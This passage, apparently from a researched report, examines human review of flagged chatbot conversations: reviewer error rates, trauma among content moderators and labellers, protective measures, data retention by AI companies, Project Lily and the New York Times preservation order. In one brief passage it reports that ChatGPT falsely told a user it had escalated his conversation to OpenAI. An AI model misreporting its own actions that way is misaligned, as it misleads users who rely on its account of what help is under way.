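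|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 65 | 900 | 7% |
| Either can refer, separate mistakes | 78 | 1,790 | 4% |
| Both must agree, separate mistakes | 52 | 9 | 85% |
| Both must agree, many shared mistakes | 58 | 450 | 11% |

The last row assumes that the second reviewer also misjudges half the harmless chats that the first misjudged, and recognises 90% of the planners that the first recognised. This seems more realistic, because both reviewers read the same ambiguous words. Under these assumptions, most of the large gain in precision disappears.

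Requiring both reviewers to agree adds little work, since the second reads only the 965 cases that the first wants to refer, which takes about 160 hours. OpenAI's practice of escalating serious cases to a more specialised investigator is similar. A second review of this kind can correct false positives, but nobody rereads the chats that the first reviewer dismissed. Rereading all of those would nearly double the work, so a company might reread only the ones with the highest scores, plus a random sample of the rest.

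Breaks might help reviewers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a coloured T. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The study did not test breaks, rotation between queues or shorter shifts. A reviewer reading about a murder plot may also be less prone to daydreaming than someone looking for letters, though that difference may fade after many similar conversations.

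Simply making people slow down has a poor record. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed, such as showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at.

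One method they describe did eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Researchers asked which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. The equivalent for chats would be to give a reviewer 20 flagged conversations and ask which is the most worrying. But someone must still decide whether that conversation is worrying enough to act on, and when another team added a yes-or-no question like this as a second step, the effect came back.

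## Workload and psychological harm among reviewers

Reviewing flagged conversations can harm people in a way that searching for coloured letters in a laboratory does not, because reviewers spend their working days reading threats, abuse and suicidal messages. Sarah, who used to read ChatGPT conversations, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to the investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished in late 2026. The investigation describes a tiny group at OpenAI that searches through millions of messages and cannot keep up.

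OpenAI has also called its team small, and only some of the team can be on duty at any given moment. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes almost five people working 35-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. A team of 20 would have about four people on duty at a time, and if one of them called in sick, the others would each have a third more to read.

Trawling presumably includes searching and skimming as well as close reading. A million messages would take about 2,800 hours at ten seconds each and nearly 17,000 hours at a minute each, which is almost a year's work for ten people.

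The work has also grown because OpenAI looks for more kinds of danger. In early 2025 its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By May 2026, reviewers were also deciding when to alert parents and trusted contacts about suicide risk. Investigators who took the job to work on fraud could therefore have ended up reading conversations with suicidal users.

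A backlog can make reading these chats more distressing. The investigation's headline describes the team as reading the darkest chats "too late to help". A reviewer may open a suicidal message, see that it is three days old, and never learn whether the writer survived. Tired reviewers may also make more mistakes, which is another reason for the company to care about their workload.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

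Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI relied on people to read and label disturbing text so that it could train software to recognise abusive language. In November 2021 it began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the work, based on company documents and interviews with four of the workers.

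About three dozen people, in three teams, labelled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. The four workers Perrigo interviewed all said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse that he had only read about.

Sama and the workers disagreed about how much each person had to read. Workers told Perrigo that they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. Mophat Okinyi, another former worker, later told the Guardian that he had read up to 700 a day. Over nine hours, a worker would have nearly eight minutes for each passage at Sama's figure, just over two minutes at 250, and 46 seconds at 700. Passages ranged from about 100 words to more than 1,000, which may explain some of the difference.

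OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 and set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Perrigo reported that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, though Sama said they could earn up to $3.74 after tax. At the contract rate, the contracts would pay for about 16,000 hours, or about 50 shifts each if 36 people shared the work equally. The workers were therefore describing harm after a few months of reading, although some may have worked much more than the average.

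The two companies also described better protection than the workers did. The four workers said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to be productive, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that staff could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. A client that leaves such protections to a contractor needs some way to check that the workers receive them.

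Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, months earlier than planned, after a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images, some of which were illegal in the United States. In July 2023, former workers on the OpenAI project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate their working conditions.

### Facebook's moderators in Nairobi

Sama also employed people in Nairobi from 2019 to 2023 to moderate Facebook posts, including videos of killings, sexual violence and suicide. In *More than 140 Kenya Facebook moderators diagnosed with severe PTSD*, published in the Guardian in December 2024, Robert Booth reported on psychiatric assessments of 144 of them. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed all 144 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The symptoms were severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases. Most of the moderators had left the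 job at least a year earlier.

All 144 had volunteered for the assessments, and they were among 185 former moderators who were suing Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. People with severe symptoms have more reason to sue and to volunteer, and a diagnosis would help their case. The moderators had also lost their jobs when Sama stopped moderating content, and job loss could cause anxiety and depression without any exposure to violent videos. The assessments had no comparison group, such as call-centre workers who had lost their jobs at the same time.

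However, self-selection cannot easily explain the whole result. About 260 moderators worked at the Nairobi office when Sama announced its closure. Even if all 144 had been among them and nobody else had PTSD, the rate would still have been 55%. The World Health Organization estimates that about 4% of people worldwide have PTSD at some point in their lives. The work could have had no effect only if the diagnoses were badly wrong or the moderators were very unusual before they took the job.

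Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case because it did not employ the moderators or operate in Kenya. In June 2023 a labour court in Nairobi disagreed. It treated Meta as the moderators' main employer and ordered the companies to provide medical and psychiatric care. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial there, in this case and in an earlier one brought by Daniel Motaung, a former moderator. Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told the BBC in 2023 that she regretted taking on the Facebook work. Sama no longer moderates harmful content.

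Moderators in the United States settled a similar lawsuit much sooner. Selena Scola brought the case in 2018, and in May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 current and former moderators. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis such as PTSD could claim more. Facebook also promised counselling and changes to the software moderators used. In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona classified one moderator's psychiatric illness as a work accident, which strengthened his claim to compensation.

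These cases make it harder for an AI company to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger or that only its contractor is responsible for it, although they did not test whether reviewing chatbot conversations causes the same harm.

### How common the harm is

Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering, including through text or images. The symptoms resemble those of PTSD and include unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, a darker view of other people, and constant alertness. A PTSD diagnosis requires that the symptoms last more than a month and seriously disrupt the person's life.

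Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a job can cause PTSD without putting the person in danger, through repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events. Exposure through electronic media counts only if it is part of someone's work, so a reviewer who reads about child abuse every day could qualify.

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a content moderator with PTSD who was seen at a hospital in Barcelona. A case report can show how the illness presents, but it can't establish how common PTSD is among moderators.

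*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a 2025 study of an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry, has one of the better survey designs. Of the company's about 200 moderators, 160 completed an anonymous questionnaire with separate scales for psychological distress, secondary trauma and wellbeing. Such a high response rate leaves less room for self-selection than an open invitation on social media would.

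Even so, the 40 people who did not answer could change the result considerably. If 30% of the 160 respondents (48 people) had serious symptoms, the rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 24% to 44%, depending on how many of the missing 40 also had them. The most distressed might have been on sick leave, or too suspicious of the company to answer a survey sent out by its own staff.

A questionnaire is also less reliable than a clinical interview. The study measured distress with the CORE-10, which has ten questions about the past week and is scored from 0 to 40. In its validation study, a cut-off of 11 identified about 90% of people with significant distress but also 14% of those without it. If 32 of 160 moderators (20%) were distressed, the test would identify 29 of them and wrongly include 18 others, so the published rate would be 29%.

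In another survey, of 188 moderators, Spence and colleagues found that those who saw distressing content more often tended to report more distress and secondary trauma. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a 2025 paper about people who deliberately provoke AI models into producing harmful content, cites these results as evidence that heavy exposure directly affects distress. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if the job merely attracted people who were already unwell.

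The survey measured reviewers' exposure to disturbing content and their distress at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Distressed people may remember more of the disturbing content they saw. Teams that handle the worst material may also have more night shifts or stricter targets, which could add to their distress. A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by measuring distress in reviewers before they start and every few months afterwards, and doing the same for colleagues in similar jobs who see no disturbing material.

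Surveys of current staff are biased in the opposite direction from the Kenyan lawsuit. They can understate the harm because the worst-affected people may already have resigned. Suppose 100 people start, 30 develop serious symptoms and 20 of those 30 leave. A survey of the remaining 80 would find serious symptoms in 10 of them, or 12.5%, although 30% of the original group had developed them.

Police officers who investigate child abuse online are a useful comparison because their employers usually choose and train them for the work. In a 2014 survey of 600 such investigators and their colleagues in the United States, Bourke and Craun found high or severe secondary traumatic stress in roughly a quarter. The respondents had volunteered to answer, and many had worked with images, but the result still suggests that careful recruitment and a sense of purpose do not prevent this stress.

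### Reading long, private conversations

Most of this evidence comes from people who review many separate posts, pictures or videos. Someone who reviews a chat may spend much longer reading one person's messages, and may learn the names of the user's children and what the user is ashamed of before reaching a message about suicide.

The reviewer may also be the only other person who knows that a user is suicidal. In Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the psychologist Vaile Wright says people feel that they can't turn to each other because they would be a burden. A Facebook moderator who sees a suicidal post can usually assume that the person's friends may see it too, but a ChatGPT reviewer can't assume this about a private chat.

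Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained and read the full logs of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. Brooks, a Canadian father, had come to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics over three weeks of talking to the chatbot. Adler knew the discovery was false, but he began to doubt his own expertise while reading, according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*. A reviewer with a week's training might find it harder to resist a persuasive delusion.

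The logs ran to more than a million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks. A reviewer with ten minutes would read about 2,500 words, a quarter of one percent of the total. Such short time limits spare reviewers much of the distress, but also keep them from seeing most of the context that is supposed to justify human review.

Brooks eventually asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. It told him that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. Anyone at OpenAI who later opened the chat would have seen that he believed the company's staff were already helping him.

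It is uncertain whether long text harms readers more than short clips. The Sama worker's visions show that words alone can produce lasting images, but the passages he read were short and came from strangers he knew nothing about. If reading a long chat makes a reviewer more sympathetic to the user, the user's suffering might be more painful to read about. The work might also feel more worthwhile, particularly if the reviewer can send an alert that brings help. Comparing reviewers who handle long chats with those who handle single messages would help answer the question, provided that the company assigned them at random.

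### Learning that someone died

Most reviewers never learn what happened to the people they read about. Some find out from the news, as the OpenAI employees who had debated the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats presumably did.

Psychologists use the term moral injury for the lasting distress, distinct from fear, that people may feel after doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates their deepest values. A reviewer who wanted to report a user and was overruled may feel betrayed by the company, while one who dismissed the case may feel guilty even if the decision was reasonable at the time. There is no public evidence about how the staff in the Tumbler Ridge case were affected.

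Research on psychiatrists gives some idea of how a user's suicide might affect a reviewer. In a 1988 survey of 259 American psychiatrists, Chemtob and colleagues found that 51% had lost a patient to suicide. Many reported stress in the following weeks comparable to that of people who seek treatment after a parent's death. The effect on a reviewer might be milder, because a psychiatrist has usually known the patient and been directly responsible for their care. But a psychiatrist can also discuss the case with colleagues and perhaps meet the family, while a reviewer may have only the transcript.

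Reviewers need to know the outcomes of some cases to learn which warning signs mattered, and hiding every death from them would make mistakes harder to correct. However, they do not all need to know the outcome of every case they handled. A separate team could study the outcomes and pass on the lessons without naming the reviewers involved. Each reviewer could decide in advance whether to be told about their own cases, though they would probably learn the outcome of a case as famous as Tumbler Ridge anyway.

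### Measures that might protect reviewers

The best-tested protections are for images. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, two researchers at Google, changed how images appeared to people doing real moderation work (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, 2019). Showing images in greyscale significantly changed the work's emotional effect. Blurring the whole image was less successful because reviewers found it difficult to work with.

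Das, Dang and Lease tested a more flexible kind of blurring in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020). Online participants saw blurred images and could uncover only the parts they needed. This reduced their exposure to harmful material without making them slower or less accurate. Both experiments measured immediate reactions and performance, so neither shows whether these tools prevent PTSD after a year of work.

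Disturbing images can be shown in greyscale, but text has no obvious equivalent. The closest might be a summary written by software, which would let the reviewer decide whether to open the full conversation. This would spare reviewers some graphic details, but a summary that called a real plan "fictional violence" could mislead them as a wrong label would. It might be safer to hide only the most graphic passages until the reviewer chooses to reveal them, and leave the rest of the conversation in its original words.

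Software can also sort the queue before anyone reads it, and whether this helps reviewers depends on what the company does with the time it saves. Suppose 100 reviewers read 4,800 chats a day, 960 of them disturbing. Each person reads 48 chats, including about ten disturbing ones. A better classifier removes 3,200 harmless chats from the queue and leaves the same 960 disturbing ones among the remaining 1,600:

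| Arrangement | Chats per reviewer each day | Disturbing chats per reviewer each day |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, 100 reviewers | 48 | 10 |
| New classifier, 100 reviewers | 16 | 10 |
| New classifier, 33 reviewers | 48 | 29 |

Suppose fewer harmless chats are flagged and the review queue shrinks to a third of its size. If the company keeps all its reviewers, each has three times as long per case and sees no more disturbing material than before. If it cuts the team to match the shorter queue, each remaining reviewer sees three times as much. Reviewing harmless chats wastes the company's money, but it also gives reviewers a rest from disturbing ones. A manager who looked only at the number of chats per person would miss the increase, because that number stays the same.

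Limiting each reviewer's time on disturbing chats exposes more people to smaller amounts. At ten minutes each, the 960 disturbing chats take 160 hours a day. Twenty people could read them in eight-hour shifts, but a two-hour daily limit would require 80. The limit is a clear improvement if people recover from small amounts, as many probably do. It could be worse if a few people are badly affected by a single chat, because a larger group will include more of them. No published trial seems to have compared different limits for moderators, so companies that set one are relying on common sense.

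It also makes sense to let reviewers choose what they read. Someone whose brother died by suicide may cope well with fraud cases but badly with suicide alerts. The choice has to be free in practice, since a worker who expects to lose a bonus or a contract for refusing a type of case is unlikely to refuse it. The choice is much easier to offer in a large team, because if four people are on duty and two avoid suicide cases, the other two must read them all.

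Counselling is the protection companies mention most often, but its form matters. A review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, examined trials of single debriefing sessions held soon after a traumatic event. The sessions did not prevent PTSD, and in one trial recipients had a higher risk of it a year later. The review advised against compulsory debriefing. Most of the trials involved accidents or injuries, so the results do not rule out a benefit from regular, voluntary therapy for reviewers, but they give good reason to doubt that one mandatory session after a disturbing conversation helps much.

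*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, published in December 2025, tracked the self-reported psychological health of moderators in a resilience training programme over 18 months. This is much more informative than a single questionnaire, but any programme can look effective if distressed participants leave. If 30 of 100 participants are distressed at the start and 15 of those 30 leave, the rate among the rest falls to 18%, even if nobody has recovered. A stronger trial would randomly choose which teams start the programme first and keep surveying people who resign.

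People who test AI models need similar help. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, they have to imagine and write harmful requests themselves and document what the model produced. Four testers from Meta asked the audience at a hackers' conference in 2024 to "be kind to your red teams". Unlike people who review images, both testers and reviewers of conversations must follow the reasoning of someone who wants to do harm. A reviewer, for example, has to imagine a plan to judge whether it is realistic.

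### Outsourcing, pay and confidentiality

When a company outsources this work, a contractor employs the reviewers and controls their shifts, targets and counselling, while the client decides how much material needs reviewing and what it will pay. If the client asks for faster decisions at the same price, the contractor has a strong incentive to cut breaks. Reviewers may then have to sue both companies to establish who was responsible, as the Nairobi moderators did.

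The gap in pay can be large even within one country. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an investigation for The Verge, Casey Newton reported that Facebook moderators employed by the outsourcing company Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona, earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee earned $240,000. The moderators had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day for when they felt overwhelmed. Low pay can add to the psychological harm, since a person with no savings can't easily leave a job that is making them ill.

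AI companies still use contractors. Those who rate ordinary chats for OpenAI sometimes see sensitive personal information, according to Cox. It is less clear who employs the people who read flagged chats. If the company employed them directly, it would at least be responsible for their health, though this would not reduce the number of chats waiting for review.

Contractors sometimes ask workers to acknowledge the psychological risk in writing. In January 2020 The Verge reported that Accenture, which moderated YouTube videos in Texas, had asked moderators to sign a statement that the work could lead to PTSD. An honest warning lets applicants turn down the job, but asking current staff to sign may mainly protect the employer, especially if they fear being fired for refusing.

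In April 2025, unions from several countries met in Nairobi and launched a global alliance of content moderators. The alliance has called for limits on exposure, an end to unrealistic targets, and mental health support that continues after people leave the job. Continued support matters because most of the Kenyan moderators were still ill more than a year after leaving, when they would normally have lost access to an employer's counselling service.

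Confidentiality agreements make harm to reviewers harder to investigate. A company has good reason to stop reviewers from repeating what users wrote, since the chats may contain medical details, confessions or the names of victims. But reviewers who are afraid of breaking an agreement may also avoid talking about their work with their families, a doctor or a researcher. In 2021 Isabella Plunkett, who moderated Facebook content in Dublin for a contractor, told an Irish parliamentary committee about the job's secrecy and the lack of proper psychiatric support.

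A workplace counsellor may not be enough, because reviewers who suspect that the counsellor reports to their manager may hide the symptoms that would get them moved to easier work. The 2025 survey of 160 moderators asked whether they had concerns about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service, and whether its staff understood the pressures of the role. A company could pay for independent therapists and state in its agreements that reviewers may describe their own health and working conditions to anyone, as long as they don't identify a user.

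## Who may read a conversation and how long it is kept

Companies' privacy policies and help pages set out how many people may open a chat and how long the company keeps it. Companies usually give users less control over flagged chats than over ordinary ones. A confidentiality agreement forbids a reviewer from repeating what a user wrote, but it doesn't limit how many people may read the chat or how long it is stored.

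The table compares the rules for personal accounts. The entries for OpenAI come mainly from its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and those for Anthropic from its *How long do you store my data?* and *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. The other entries come from the three companies' privacy pages and, for Meta's contractors, press reports.

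| Company | Ordinary chats | After a flag or human review | Does deleting the chat remove that copy? | Who may read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days (Nov 2026) | No fixed limit if OpenAI bans the content or account (Aug 2026) | Not always (Nov 2026) | Authorised staff and outside service providers (Oct 2026) |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days (July 2026) | Up to 2 years for the chat and 7 for its safety scores (July 2026) | Apparently not (July 2026) | A few model-training staff, if the user allows training; safety reviewers not described (Aug 2026) |
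| Google | 18 months by default (2025) | Up to 3 years after human review (2025) | No (2025) | Trained reviewers, some from outside companies (2026) |
| Microsoft | 18 months by default (2025) | No separate limit given (2025) | Not stated (2025) | Reviewers and some outside research organisations (2026) |
| Meta | No fixed limit given (2025) | No separate limit given (2025) | Not stated (2025) | Trained reviewers and outside contractors (2025) |

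*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared six American developers' privacy policies and found that all six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default and that some kept the data indefinitely. A user can at least tell when Anthropic's seven-year period ends, which isn't possible with OpenAI's open-ended wording, although seven years may look worse.

### A chat deleted the day after a flag

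Suppose Daniel, the invented user who asked about night guards, tells a chatbot that he is writing a crime story. On 1 December 2026 software flags the chat as attack planning, and on 2 December he deletes it.

If he was using Claude, the chat disappears from his history at once. Anthropic would normally erase it from storage by 1 January 2027, but because the chat was flagged, the company may keep his messages and Claude's replies until about December 2028, and the classifier's scores until about December 2033.

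An automated flag is enough to trigger these longer periods. Anthropic mentions no shorter period for when a reviewer decides the flag was wrong. In the earlier example of police referrals, software flagged 90,000 harmless people a year. A company that kept one flagged chat from each of them for two years would be storing about 180,000 of their conversations at any time.

Anthropic also keeps the scores longer than the text that could explain them. If software flagged Daniel again in 2030, Anthropic might still have a record that an old chat had scored 97% for attack planning, but not the chat in which he mentioned the story. Anthropic has not made public whether reviewers see old scores. If they do, one false positive could make another more likely.

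If Daniel was using ChatGPT, neither he nor OpenAI's support staff can restore the deleted chat. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has to keep it longer for security or legal reasons. If OpenAI bans him, it may keep the data to protect its services from abuse, and it sets no time limit for this. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) has the same clause. If a reviewer dismisses the flag, the 30 days presumably apply, although the loose wording could allow a longer period.

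Deleting the chat could therefore weaken an appeal, because Daniel would no longer have the messages about his story, while the people judging him might still have them. In Europe, he could ask OpenAI for a copy under his legal right of access.

Other copies may also survive. If Daniel had saved a floor plan to his ChatGPT library, he would have to delete it separately. If he had allowed training and OpenAI had already separated a copy of the chat from his identity, deleting the original would not remove that copy. He also could not delete anything OpenAI had already sent to the police. Anthropic may keep de-identified training data for up to five years, though it promises not to train future models on a chat the user has deleted.

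If a human reviewer reviews a Gemini chat before the user deletes it, Google keeps a copy for up to three years. Google stores this copy separately from the user's account, so the user cannot delete it.

Some flagged chats are worth keeping. If OpenAI had erased the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account 30 days after banning it, investigators would have had nothing from it to examine eight months later. Companies also need the text to decide appeals and audit bans. There is much less reason to keep a chat once a reviewer has dismissed the flag. A company could erase most dismissed chats after, say, 90 days and keep a small random sample to check how often reviewers dismiss real threats.

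OpenAI allows authorised staff and service providers to open chats for four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping a user or fixing a fault, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Users can opt out only of model improvement. The company logs each access but does not offer ChatGPT users a way to see the log.

Some of Anthropic's business customers can see when an Anthropic employee has viewed their data. The log described in *Access Transparency* records each view of covered content with a reason code, but does not record automated processing. A similar log for consumers would tell Daniel that someone had read his chat. The company might have to delay the entry during an investigation to avoid warning a real attacker.

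### What businesses can switch off

Business customers can often prevent almost all human review. Under the strictest option, zero data retention, the AI company does not store prompts or replies after processing a request.

The table shows the main options. Meta is missing because its assistant is mainly a consumer product.

| Service | Default | What the customer can change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
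| OpenAI's API (Nov 2026) | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | With approval, keep its content out of the logs | Human checks of suspected child abuse images |
| Anthropic's most capable models (Nov 2026) | At least 30 days | For eligible customers, temporary zero retention | Real-time classifiers and enforcement |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | No human review for abuse monitoring | Nothing to switch off | Real-time automated monitoring |
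| Gemini in Google Workspace (2025) | No human review outside the organisation without permission | How long to keep chat history | Automated safety filters |

Companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products through its API are exempt from human review if they have zero retention, but OpenAI can withdraw this exemption. According to its documentation for developers, it can make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after notifying them in writing. It may then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs that people cannot review unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep the chats that its classifiers flag and have people read them.

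Anthropic briefly took a stricter approach. On 9 June 2026 it began keeping prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, as its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. The company argued that some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker who splits a cyberattack into 50 innocent-looking coding questions may not trigger a classifier that judges each question alone.

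The rule shut out customers that could not let another company store their data. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). On 19 August OpenAI announced that Private Safety Processing, its monitoring system that hides content from staff, would look for patterns across requests. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted the two companies' policies. About two weeks later, after talks with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic described the system's protection as equivalent to zero retention, according to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026).

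The word "drops" in Willing's headline overstates the change. In the late November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30 days is still the default retention period for the strongest models. While Anthropic introduces the new system, eligible customers can use the generally available ones with zero retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic can withdraw that permission.

Both new systems can keep the records in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that when the company's software flags content, OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the alert. The customer can investigate and choose to share the conversation with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

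This works well when an outsider has stolen a customer's login, which Anthropic says has happened, because the customer wants to find the intruder. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI can still cut off a customer based on the alerts, but only the customer would have the text that could show whether the alerts were right.

Companies won this protection within three months because they could take their business elsewhere, but individual users have no comparable option. Even ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history and aren't used for training, may stay on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

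### Project Lily

A leak in September 2026 about Project Lily, in which OpenAI contractors read ChatGPT conversations, showed how the rules for ordinary chats worked in practice. The leaked material included instruction manuals, Slack messages and transcripts of real conversations, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarizes Cox's report. The contractors worked separately from the teams that look for threats and self-harm.

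The reviewers checked whether ChatGPT had answered the question and marked it down for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". The bot was not supposed to pretend to be human, for example by starting a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". One reviewer called the work "very rote" and said the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other. The job paid more than $50 an hour, many times the take-home pay of the Kenyan workers who had labelled text for OpenAI.

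The contractors did not see usernames, but above some conversations they saw a summary of what ChatGPT had stored about the user. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, writes that the summary sometimes included the person's past uses of the chatbot and where they might live. A neighbour could recognise someone from their town, an unusual job and a sick child.

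OpenAI first runs a model called Privacy Filter over the chats to remove personal details. In an August 2025 document, OpenAI (2025) advertised the filter's "state-of-the-art precision". But a filter with perfect precision could still miss half of the personal details, and missed details matter more for users' privacy than text removed by mistake. According to Constantin, OpenAI itself warns on the model's page that the filter can overlook uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

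Even a good filter will often miss an identifying detail in a long conversation. If it catches 97% of such details and its mistakes are independent, a chat with 20 of them has a 46% chance of reaching the reviewer with at least one still in it.

The chance that a contractor reads any particular user's chat is small. If 300 contractors each worked 35 hours a week and read ten chats an hour, they would read 105,000 chats a week. With 900 million users, that would be about one user in 8,600 each week, or one in 165 over a year if they never read the same user twice. Only the number of users is a real figure. The others are assumptions, and OpenAI has not published how many chats the contractors read.

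OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details could get through. When he asked where it told users that people might read their chats, it did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. An OpenAI help page, in its October 2026 version, lists the four reasons for access and warns users "do not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used". But another page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, whose title would probably attract users curious about the subject, did not mention human readers in August, a month before the leak.

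Project Lily seems to have complied with OpenAI's rules on access, because improving the models is one of the four permitted reasons. But OpenAI failed to make clear to users that people might read their conversations. A user who knew that ChatGPT learned from conversations could reasonably have thought that only software read them.

Users can keep their chats out of such projects by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The setting has several gaps:

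- OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after the user opts out, but makes no such promise about older ones.
- A thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply lets OpenAI use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out.
- OpenAI may train on chats from some special-access cybersecurity sessions whatever the setting.

Anthropic told Cox that its human review for model improvement covers users who have the training setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. If a user later turns the setting off, the company stops using both old and new chats for future training. But when Anthropic asked existing users to choose in 2025, the switch it showed them was already on, so some people counted as willing may have clicked past it without making a choice.

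### The court order that stopped deletion

In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats that it had promised to erase. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The Times argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might delete the evidence.

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered hundreds of millions of users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including chats they had deleted, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI's big privacy problem*. The order did not affect the Enterprise version or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI told users that the order did not change their training settings.

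OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end it, and OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats stopped on 26 September 2025. The company returned to its 30-day rule for new deletions but still had to keep the chats it had already preserved. These were stored separately, and only a small legal and security team could access them. OpenAI said this material dated from April to September. The April chats were probably ones users had deleted in the weeks before the order but OpenAI had not yet erased.

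In June 2025, OpenAI kept a user's chat about an illness even if the user had followed the instructions for deleting it. A privacy policy cannot override a court order, so OpenAI could not have promised to delete the chat regardless. The order did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had none of their conversations to preserve.

The Times also asked for a sample of 20 million conversations, a request OpenAI publicly opposed in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). In January 2026 Stein upheld an order that OpenAI hand over the sample after removing identifying details. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so the sample did not depend on the preservation order. The publishers' lawyers and experts could then read conversations by people who had never heard of the case. As with Project Lily, the users' privacy depended partly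 on software finding every identifying detail.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both safety review and quality review. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is legally responsible for the data of users in the European Economic Area, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally lead an investigation. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches.

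A company must tell people what it will use their data for and who will receive it. Constantin argues that a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, makes this duty hard for OpenAI to avoid. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from people affected by a Spanish bank's collapse, replacing their names with codes that Deloitte could not trace. The court ruled that the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data and depends on whether that organisation, rather than the recipient, can identify them. The case concerned a parallel law for EU institutions, but the reasoning applies well to OpenAI, which would still have to tell users about its contractors even if the contractors could not see usernames.

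OpenAI's Europe policy mentions vendors and service providers, and the GDPR allows a company to name categories of recipients. But the regulation also requires clear and plain language, and few people would conclude from "service providers" that a contractor might read their conversations about private matters, such as a divorce.

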